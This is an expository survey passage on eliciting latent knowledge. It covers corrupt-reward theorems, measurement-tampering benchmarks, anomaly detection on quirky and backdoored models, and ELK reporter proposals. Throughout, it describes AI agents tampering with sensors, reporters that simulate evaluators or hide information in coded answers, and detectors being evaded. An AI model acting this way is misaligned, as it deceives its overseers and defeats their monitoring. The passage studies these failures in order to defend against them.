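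If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything at all, no agent can be sure of doing well. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every world with a mirror image, in which the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(*s*) and the corruption function is C⁻_s(*x*) = C_s(1 − *x*). The two changes cancel:

C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(*s*)) = C_s(Ṙ(*s*)).

The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Suppose it acts for 100 steps and earns a true reward of G in the first world. In the mirror world it earns 100 − G. If the best policy in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10, the same is true in the mirror world, with the policies swapped. The agent's regret is 90 − G in the first world and 90 − (100 − G) = G − 10 in the second. These add up to 80, so at least one must be 40 or more, which is half of what the worst policy would lose. The general theorem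 has the same factor of one half. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar reversal to show that an observer cannot infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, whereas here the agent itself cannot infer the reward.

The house robot therefore cannot tell from its observations whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can get to any state and stay there, that most states have a reasonably high true reward, and that only a few give false readings. They consider two agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. One maximises the observed reward, while the other treats the observed reward purely as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. With ten states that might be corrupt, each agent can still lose 0.9 per step in the long run, out of a maximum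 of 1. After exploring, the agent settles on the state it considers best. But its observations also fit a world in which just two readings are false, that state is worth only 0.1, and the state that looks worst is worth 1.

An agent that maximises the reward signal and one that maximises the expected true reward could both end up standing in the shower. The first has the wrong objective, while the second has the right objective and a false belief, so an observer could not identify a goal failure from this behaviour alone.

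Both agents fail because they learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a false reading. Everitt and colleagues suggest decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about each state from elsewhere, for example by watching what a supervisor chooses or by receiving an occasional careful human evaluation. Suppose there are two states, and in each one the agent receives the same report, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If at most one state produces false reports, this report must be true, because otherwise both states would be producing false reports. Under the same assumption, an ordinary agent would observe only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, so it could rule out just one of the four possibilities, that the first state is worth 1 and the second 0.

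If at most *q* states produce false reports, the agent can learn all the true rewards provided it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. With *q* = 2, for example, at least three of any five reports on a reward are correct, so the agent can rely on the majority. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected true reward then loses almost nothing per step, on average, in the long run.

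The vault's owner could apply the same rule to five witnesses, but would need to know that no more than two of them could be wrong. Without a limit like this, the owner couldn't tell whether every report was true or every report was false in a consistent way. Everitt and colleagues consider a limit plausible for sensory faults, which depend on where the agent is. They think other errors, such as a supervisor's irrational choices, probably need different assumptions.

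### Why more sensors may not help

Suppose the vault has three sensors, which all read positive if the diamond is safe. If the diamond is gone, each sensor independently has a 5% chance of reading positive. Before looking at the sensors, the owner thinks the diamond is equally likely to be safe or gone.

The chance that a failure produces three positive readings is 0.05³ = 0.000125. After seeing three positives, the owner should therefore put the chance of failure at

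0.000125 / (1 + 0.000125) ≈ 0.0125%.

Now suppose that 4% of failures come with tampering that makes every sensor read positive. A failure then produces three positives with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.000125 = 0.04012, and the chance of failure after three positives is

0.04012 / (1 + 0.04012) ≈ 3.9%.

This is about 300 times higher than the estimate that ignored tampering. Adding sensors barely lowers it:

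| Sensors, all positive | Chance of failure without tampering | Chance of failure with tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.76% | 8.09% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4.07% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 3.86% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 3.85% |

The chance of failure after positive readings never falls below 0.04 / 1.04, or about 3.85%, however many sensors the owner buys. It is higher for harder tasks. If only 10% of attempts succeed, three positive readings leave a 27% chance of failure. The 4% may also rise if the owner trains the agent on these readings, because training would reward tampering as much as success.

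A sensor that tampering cannot affect would help a great deal. If the owner adds a fourth sensor with the same 5% error rate, and tampering affects only the first three, the chance of failure is 0.2% when all four read positive. This sensor plays the same role as a safe state in Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

More sensors also help if the agent has to defeat each one separately. Suppose each attempt at tampering has a 90% chance of working on each sensor. With three sensors, about 26% of attempts would leave at least one negative reading, and with ten, about 63% would. So before adding another camera, the owner should check whether the agent would need a separate step to fool it, or could fool all the cameras by altering one computer that handles their pictures.

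### The measurement tampering benchmark

Failed tampering attempts leave the owner with examples where the sensors disagree. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether such examples could help catch the successful attempts. They started with a language model trained to predict several measurements from a description of a situation. Like the predictor in the vault, such a model may have to work out what really happened. They aimed to turn this model into a tampering detector without ever telling it the truth about the difficult cases.

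Each of their datasets has two parts. In the trusted set, the situations are simple enough for people to understand, and the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted set contains harder situations, in which the measurements may all be positive even though the outcome did not occur. When all the measurements are positive, Roger and colleagues call the case a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. They scored each detector by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one.

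The first dataset represents the vault in Python as a list containing a diamond object, which a protector and a robber act on through short pieces of code. Three measurements then record the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code behind the other two measurements before the robber takes the diamond. The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake.

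The other three datasets use ordinary text and longer programs:

- **Generated stories.** An AI in a story has to make a certain profit by a deadline, and describes its plan. Some plans involve deceiving the auditor, for instance with a forged bank website. The language model GPT-4 supplied both the measurements (what an auditor would find by checking the website, phoning the bank and examining transactions) and the "truth" about whether the money was there.
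- **Text properties.** The input is a text with a list of conditional edits, such as "if the text is technical, add ranting". The detector has to tell whether the last condition holds. If it does, the edits add joy, predictions and a film reference, and the measurements check for these three things. Edits triggered by other conditions can produce the same things.
- **Function correctness.** The detector has to tell whether a program is correct, and the measurements are its test results. For example, a function that should add two numbers might instead double the first one. It would pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

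The simplest approach is to train the model on the trusted set and hope it learns to recognise the outcome rather than the readings. Training it on all the measurements is another baseline, but this rewards it for predicting that a tampered sensor will read positive. An evaluation simulator has the same problem, because it gives answers its evaluator would accept as true.

The more promising techniques use the activations of the model that predicts the measurements. *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples, where nobody tampered, from untrusted ones where the measurements disagree. The researchers then apply the probe to cases where all the measurements are positive, hoping that successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model. *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the assumption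 that fake positives look stranger than real ones. A third technique removes the direction in the activations that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set, so the probe has to rely on something else.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model. The model still learns to predict each measurement, but the researchers leave out part of the untrusted data when training it to predict whether all the measurements are positive. They hope this overall prediction will then depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

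For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the true answers, which a real overseer would not have. The table shows how well the underlying models predicted individual measurements and how well the techniques performed.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting a measurement | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Python vault | 0.97 | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
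| Generated stories | 0.92 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines, but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No technique did significantly better than the baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe their vault results inconsistently. They write in the detailed results that no technique came close to the probe trained on the true answers, but in the summary and discussion that four nearly matched it. In both accounts, the techniques beat the baselines. On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted set did worse than guessing. Some feature that marked positive examples in the simple stories was more common among the fakes in the harder ones.

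The two weakest results come from the datasets where the models were worst at predicting the measurements, so the models may not have learned the truth. These datasets also lack strong evidence of failed tampering. A program that passes four out of five tests usually just has a bug, whereas a vault whose contents are shiny but not hard suggests tampering.

Even the good result on the vault came under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand, and no agent was trying to get past the detector. In practice, an agent rewarded for consistent measurements would produce few of the inconsistent examples that the best technique needs. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or developers could train a copy of the agent to tamper in a safer environment.

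In a post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers argue that detecting measurement tampering is probably the most important and tractable part of eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is an AI that runs a power plant. It could fail by buying electricity instead of generating it, or by hacking the meters, and good enough measurements would reveal either failure unless the AI tampered with them. A reviewer in the comments doubts that anyone can build such robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks. The objection seems right for work such as research, where success may not be measurable for years, but it has less force for a vault or a power plant.

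The same reviewer was disappointed by how few researchers had taken up the benchmark, but some later work uses it. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) introduces a method for situations where two possible explanations always coincide in the training data, as the diamond and the readings do in the trusted set. The method trains several predictors together and encourages them to disagree confidently on some of the new cases, so that each learns a different explanation. It performed strongly at detecting measurement tampering, though someone would still have to decide which predictor is tracking the diamond.

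*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the team behind the benchmark, also links it to research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. Its main concern is tampering that earns a higher reward and that human supervisors cannot understand. The measurements then act like a weak supervisor whose labels are wrong in the cases that matter.

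### Positive for the usual reason

When the diamond is safe, the sensors agree because they are all recording the same diamond, but after successful tampering, they agree because someone designed the false readings to match. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the original vault example, hopes to detect this difference inside the model that predicts the readings, using an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. This approach tests whether the model produced an output by the same internal process as in cases that people trust, without requiring them to understand that process fully.

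Roger and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary robot called Rob, who understands how the predictor works on trusted examples but knows nothing else. Rob examines how the predictor arrived at a positive reading for the first sensor, then guesses its predictions for the others. If the diamond is there, Rob recognises the step that detects it and expects the other readings to be positive too. If somebody has tampered with the first sensor, Rob doesn't recognise the computation and cannot tell what the others will show.

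A detector like this could provide the independent evidence that an extra camera cannot. Suppose it catches 90% of tampering and wrongly flags 5% of other cases. In the example with three sensors, the chance of failure after three positive readings and no flag would be about 0.4%, compared with 3.9% without the detector.

This works only if there is an efficient way to tell the two processes apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a test for prime numbers to show how there might not be one. The Fermat test checks whether *n* is prime by picking a random smaller number *a* and calculating whether *aⁿ* − *a* is a multiple of *n*. Primes always pass, and almost all other numbers soon fail. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

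The smallest of these is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. A prime p passes for a simpler reason, which is that its only prime factor is p, and p − 1 is a multiple of itself. A number can therefore pass for either reason, and we can't tell which from the result.

False positives become dangerous when somebody searches for positive results. A person who searches for a large prime with some unusual property, using only the Fermat test, may end up with a Carmichael number, a composite that can pass the test, if the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers. Similarly, an owner who searches for plans that make the sensors show a diamond may end up with one that tampers with the sensors if plans that protect the diamond are rare.

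Better tests for primes exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which keeps halving the exponent. For a prime *n*, if some power leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *n*, the power with half that exponent must leave either 1 or *n* − 1. With *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 561 cannot be prime. But people knew the Fermat test long before anyone discovered a test like this, and there is no obvious way to derive the better test from it automatically. Training might likewise produce a network that predicts sensor readings well without producing anything that separates real diamonds from fake ones.

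ARC knows of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that people cannot efficiently tell apart. But it gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. One reason is that the claim would have to hold for every possible computation, including those in number theory. Another is that nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for counterexamples.

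If the claim is false, the problem extends beyond anomaly detection. Rewarding an agent for honest answers would not help, because training cannot produce an ability that no efficient algorithm has, and interpretability would face the same obstacle. In a sense, the agent itself would not know whether it was protecting the diamond or faking the picture, so it would have no belief for the owner to extract. It would then be hard to draw the usual distinction between a belief failure and a goal failure. ARC warns against dismissing such cases as honest mistakes while "knowledge" remains so vague, since the agent could still do enormous harm.

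One fallback ARC considers is making the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task is easier. The owner could use other AI systems to look for weaknesses and treat anything odd in the recordings as suspicious. But sensor readings are stored in a database, and an agent that gained control of it could change them all at once. Safety would also depend on the defenders staying physically stronger than systems looking for ways to tamper.

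A less demanding version aims only to prevent accidental tampering. If nobody could fool the sensors by accident, the owner could look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the agent that proposes plans. This could work even if the part that predicts the plans' results cannot distinguish success from tampering. ARC also suggests checking whether an agent understands its surroundings well enough to know when it is tampering and, if it does, relying on detectors that work only in that case.

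### Tests on quirky and backdoored models

Researchers cannot easily obtain models that tamper with sensors without being trained to, so they test mechanistic anomaly detection on models trained to behave in two ways. A "quirky" model answers a question correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but uses a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. When adding two numbers for Bob, for example, it makes the first digit of the sum one too high. The detector is trained only on Alice's cases and has to flag Bob's.

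The research group EleutherAI realised that this was too easy, because a detector could score perfectly just by noticing which name was in the prompt (*MAD research update*). So in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 names for each character. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. With the extra names, detection got much harder in many tasks and easier in almost none.

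Most of the detectors measure how far a model's activations are from those on trusted examples. The best one also used a pool of unlabelled test cases to find the directions in which activations vary more than they do on trusted examples. Its average AUROC across tasks was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that scored each case without such a pool reached at most 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. An owner who wants to catch the first theft would have to do so without such a pool.

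The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Some of Llama's low scores on other tasks arose because it had never properly learned to answer differently for Bob. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still did no better than chance on those tasks. In the population task, the correct answers unintentionally shifted from "true" in the easy questions to "false" in the hard ones. This shift cannot fully explain the result, because the detectors still worked on Mistral despite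 it.

Using several detectors would not have helped much, for the same reason that more cameras may not help. Across tasks and layers, the scores of one pair of activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, and those of another pair 0.99. Detectors that estimated how changes inside the network would affect its answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

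A newer method gets much better results on a different kind of model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its performance on trusted examples and on the case being checked. If performance on both rises and falls together, the model probably handles the case with the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples. If it doesn't, the method flags the case.

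Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a trigger. One of their language models insulted the user whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method detected this with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four detectors based on activations reached 0.761. Another model was trained with a penalty for activations that revealed its backdoor. On that model, their method scored 1.000 and the best of the other detectors scored 0.910.

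The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in quirky arithmetic, but that test used only the two original names and questions no harder than the training ones. The result therefore does not show that the method would succeed where Johnston and colleagues' detectors failed.

The method is slow. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it took about 12 seconds per case, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. It also needs trusted examples in which the model reached the right output in the normal way. In an image model, putting the backdoor's trigger into 5% of the trusted examples reduced the AUROC of one version of the method from 0.984 to 0.931.

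The method also flags unfamiliar images and images that someone has altered to fool the model, neither of which involves a backdoor. In one experiment, these images clustered separately from the backdoored ones, so the method can show that two anomalies differ. But a camera covered in snow and a camera covered by a photograph might both trigger the alarm, and the vault's owner would have to investigate to tell which had happened.

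## Training an agent to report what it knows

The agent's predictor has information about the photograph in front of the lens, so the owner could ask the agent whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the agent honestly answered "no", the owner could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

To make this possible, Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. The predictor works out what is happening before it produces its picture, and the reporter answers questions using what the predictor has worked out. The trainers need questions whose answers they know, so they let a weak AI run the vault, since its plans are easy to follow and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They reward the reporter for correct answers and hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow the plans.

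### Two reporters with the same score

At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out. If the predictor stores what is at each point in the room, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and puts the result into words. The *human simulator* uses only the agent's actions and the video, including the part that the predictor forecasts, to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

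| Situation | Diamond | A person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the agent stops the thief | Safe | Safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Training: obvious tampering | Gone | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Later: tampering that nobody can spot | Gone | Safe | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which the trainers cannot include because they would label it wrongly. If they included it anyway, or made any other mistake, the simulator would score higher than the other reporter because it would copy the mistake. An owner who used the simulator to vet plans would again select plans that fool people.

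Christiano and colleagues test proposals with a game in which a "builder" suggests a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training would produce a dishonest reporter. Because the breaker's world only has to be possible, a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

### Three proposals and their counterexamples

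One proposal is to find training cases that fool an observer but whose true answer somebody knows. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label the results. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one, while an observer thinks of three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would answer "safe" and be penalized in training.

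The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels whenever the direct translator does, but still fails when the agent exploits an undiscovered fact about transistors. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, so that the simulator would fail only when the agent exploits facts beyond what the operator has learned. But training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor, since training can produce accurate predictions that nobody understands.

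In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for further ideas, which received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 (*ELK prize results*, 2022). Some entrants proposed more sensors, or sensors harder to fool. In one version, the owner installs microphones and seismographs that the predictor is never trained to predict, and shows their readings only to the people who label the answers. A reporter that simulates someone watching the camera would then get some answers wrong.

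However, the predictor may infer that the extra sensors exist and estimate what they will show. The reporter can then simulate a person who has seen all the readings, and the owner will end up selecting plans that fool the hidden sensors as well. The owner could keep all mention of these sensors out of the training data, but a system that learns a lot about people will probably also learn that they build devices such as microphones.

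Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that are hard to predict from the video. If two situations produce identical video, but one has a real diamond and the other has a photograph of one, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the translator gives different answers. The reward therefore seems to favour the translator.

A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness. If a person who saw the video would be 90% sure that the diamond was safe, the simulator answers "gone" in an arbitrary 10% of such cases. This makes its answers hard to predict without making them depend on whether the diamond is safe.

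A stronger version rewards only answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not help, but the reporter could still send useful information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The trainers could standardise the wording and drop irrelevant questions. But if people cannot rule out tampering, the video leaves many questions unanswered, and the answer to "Did anyone touch the camera?" could itself become part of the code. ARC awarded prizes to proposals of this kind because breaking them also requires assuming that such a code takes little enough computation to be practical.

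### Honest answers and true answers

Each of these counterexamples shows that one method fails. Friedl and colleagues wanted a result about feedback in general, which required precise definitions. They describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of items joined by arrows. Some items are facts about the world, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the score the agent receives in training. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes the fact before deciding.

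Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run from these three measurements to its answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the weather station does not record it, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the answer. Sunshine is latent for the agent, which can only infer it from the reports. The developers see the same reports, so sunshine is latent for them too, and no arrow can run from it to the score. They can check an answer about temperature against the recorded value, but they have no such record for sunshine.

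An agent may know more than its developers because it observes more, or because it makes better use of the same observations. Friedl and colleagues mention a drone that shares its laser scans with its operator. Both have the same point cloud, but only the drone can make out the objects' shapes.

Suppose somebody asks about a fact Y after the agent has observed *o*. The answer *y* is *truthful* if Y really has the value *y*. It is *honest* if no other value *y′* seems more likely to the agent:

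P_A(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(Y = *y′* | *o*),

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An agent that thinks sunshine is 60% likely and answers "sunny" is honest, whatever the weather was. To count as an honest agent, it must answer this way every time and under all conditions. The definition concerns flat assertions and leaves out confidence. An honest vault agent would answer "safe" whether it was 51% or 99% sure, a difference that the owner would certainly want to know about.

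Developers usually cannot see an agent's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly. They can reward true answers that they can check, and Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which this is equivalent to rewarding honesty. The agent's observations must determine the answer, and the agent must be capable enough. Here, a fully capable agent is one that chooses the best policy however conditions change. If such an agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, and the developers check its answers against another station, it stops reporting zero and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

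The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent this adaptable must have a nearly correct model of its environment. If the agent's score is always within δ of the best possible, its probabilities are off by at most Cδ for some constant C. Since the observations determine the answer, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess, so a policy is honest exactly when it is truthful.

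The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its score. That fits a weather reporter better than a vault agent, whose answers influence what the owner does next. A report of temperature, rain and wind also rarely settles whether the sun was shining. But rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the agent is uncertain. If a perfect judge checks the answers, an agent that thinks sunshine is 60% likely can expect 0.6 points for "sunny" and 0.4 for "not sunny", so it expects a higher score from reporting its best guess.

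Economists have ways to reward honesty. For example, in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what they think the object is worth. This works because the winner actually receives the object. But eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires an agent that stays honest after training, when nobody checks or rewards its answers.

### When the judge can be wrong

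In practice, the evaluator who judges the agent cannot observe everything either. The evaluator guesses the answer and gives the agent 1 point for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing. Random errors do little harm. If the evaluator marks 10% of answers wrongly at random, an agent that knows the truth still earns 0.9 points on average by reporting it.

Systematic errors are worse. Suppose the evaluator thinks every warm day is sunny, and the agent reads a report of a warm day with heavy rain. The agent thinks the day was probably overcast, but the evaluator will give a point for "sunny" and nothing for "overcast". Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, as here, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal for the training reward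 is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers its evaluator would accept as true.

The theorem assumes an optimal agent and a strict standard of honesty. A single pattern of mistakes is enough to make the optimal agent dishonest, even if it lies only about warm, rainy days. A real agent might never learn such a rare pattern, in which case it would stay honest and lose a few points.

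Theorem 5.2 assumes no mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that learns to judge whether computer programs are correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle bugs in some later programs. The AI can get full marks in training either by predicting whether a program is correct or by predicting whether the engineer would call it correct.

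The proof compares two rewards, one for the best guess about the truth and one for agreeing with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same policies are optimal for both. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and always pursues agreement with the evaluator is therefore optimal in training, but it gives false answers as soon as it meets conditions in which the evaluator errs. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that are optimal in training, it may produce this one.

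An evaluation simulator is an example of goal misgeneralisation, like the CoinRun agents that learned to run right. It can have the same accurate beliefs as an honest agent and differ only in what it is trying to achieve with its answers. Asking it whether it is honest would not expose it, because it would give the answer the evaluator expects.

### How much the theorem rules out

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a narrower result than its title suggests. Theorem 5.2 states that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, and it applies only if the training is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. A method that always produced honest agents would still meet this definition if the developers had no grounds to expect that outcome. The theorem therefore rules out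 a guarantee based on training scores alone, but it does not establish how often training would go wrong.

The paper's summary applies the result too broadly, to every training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on behaviour. Two methods can use identical feedback and still tend to find different agents among those with full marks. If developers knew that such a tendency favoured honesty, their method would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply.

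*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions earlier in training. It also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. If reporting what is there is simpler than reporting what a person would believe, training may well produce an agent that does the former.

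A translator that reports what the predictor knows may not be simpler than a human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translator may grow with it. If the predictor tracks atoms, the rule for identifying a diamond from those atoms could become more complicated than a model of a person. They consider a penalty on computing time more promising than a penalty on complexity, since the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made.

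*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also discusses penalising a reporter for relying on late steps in the predictor's computation. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that a theft will happen, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. But the predictor sometimes knows what people will believe before it knows what is true. For example, a thief might rig the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that the owner will think the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible would answer "safe".

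Developers can also try to steer how an agent generalises. Some contest entrants suggested training a reporter to imitate a series of increasingly careful judges, then asking it to imitate a better judge than any in the series. ARC objected that the reporter might learn how each judge's labels were produced, and behave badly when asked to imitate a judge who could never have existed.

Harris and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. Their model had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and its reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied from 0.5 to 1.5. A label in each prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, the researchers tested the model with a label it had never seen, which described an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model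 trained without labels. The results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

The experiment is an easier test than ELK. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, so telling the truth earned more whenever the reward for wrongly agreeing was below 1. The model only had to extend a pattern it could learn in training, whereas a vault agent would have to stay honest in cases where no trainer had ever been able to reward honesty.

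Another approach uses no human labels, so it avoids human labelling mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for labels that all reflect a single concept, according to the model itself. The paper reports that an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about as well overall as one trained on human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on maths and code. However, "what people would believe" is also a single concept, so a model could apply it just as consistently as truth.

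*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) presents evidence that this kind of confusion is common. The researchers built datasets in which some feature other than truth stood out, and every prompting and probing method they studied did worse on them, including methods that learn from easy questions and then answer hard ones. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but did not solve the problem. In real use, nobody would have the true answers, so such failures could go unnoticed.

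Testing how well honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones has the same limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers training an AI to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that it can also predict whether a model will scheme once deployed. The training covers only how models behave in experiments, so it is no better than those experiments.

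Feedback that uses the agent's internal state would avoid Theorem 5.2 more directly. If developers could see that an agent believed the diamond was gone, they could mark the answer "safe" as dishonest even though the evaluator would accept it. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator would then earn different scores. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods for this. *Returning to ARC* describes ARC's current agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do and using them to detect misalignment.

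Such feedback needs a way of reading the agent's beliefs that stays reliable while the agent is trained against it. Some contest entrants proposed penalising reporters whose internal workings resembled a model of human judgement. ARC's counterexample was a human simulator whose workings are scrambled, so that it does the same job without resembling such a model. Training could favour this simulator if scrambling is easy compared with translating honestly.

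### When the agent has different concepts

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Without this assumption, their definition of honesty may not apply. For example, if the agent has no variable for "the diamond", there is no probability P_A that the diamond is on the pedestal, and so no most likely answer to give.

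Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology mismatch" for cases where an AI divides up the world differently from people. An AI might keep track of atoms where people see objects, or predict events in a society without representing what any individual wants. They worried most about messier cases, in which the AI's way of dividing up the world has no short description in human terms. They were unsure whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved.

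Suppose tiny machines replace the diamond's atoms one by one over a year. An AI that tracks atoms could describe the process perfectly, but "Is my diamond still there?" has no settled answer, so the AI isn't hiding anything by failing to give one. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline questions aside. They ask only that the AI not give clearly wrong answers to simple questions when it knows better, such as saying the diamond is still there when it knows a thief has taken it.

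Asking an AI to explain itself in ordinary language does not remove the difficulty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that describes observed and latent facts in the same language. The system states its reasons, and training penalises it if the probabilities of its statements are inconsistent with each other. The paper acknowledges that the network could still hold beliefs that these statements cannot express. Christiano and colleagues separately question consistency checks because a dishonest reporter could learn to tell consistent stories.

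There is also a logical objection to treating the reporter as a translator. A translator needs a dictionary, and more than one can fit the trainers' answers. Suppose one variable in the predictor is 1 when the diamond is on the pedestal, and another is 1 when the camera will show a diamond. The two always agree in training, so the trainers' answers are all true under the correct dictionary, which pairs "the diamond is on the pedestal" with the first variable, and under a wrong one, which pairs it with the second. When a photograph covers the lens, a reporter with the wrong dictionary answers "yes", which is in a sense a faithful translation because the camera variable is 1.

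Requiring the answers to be consistent would not rule out such dictionaries. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. That interpretation may need infinitely many objects, which no network contains, but there are still a great many ways to match words to the parts of a large network. A reporter could choose the answers that people expect and then find an interpretation that makes them true.

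In clear cases, though, the AI's other abilities can show which dictionary is right. Christiano and colleagues list several signs that, taken together, suggest a model knows that its answer is wrong:

- The model can predict how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases.
- Some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact in question.
- Its predictions succeed because of that feature.

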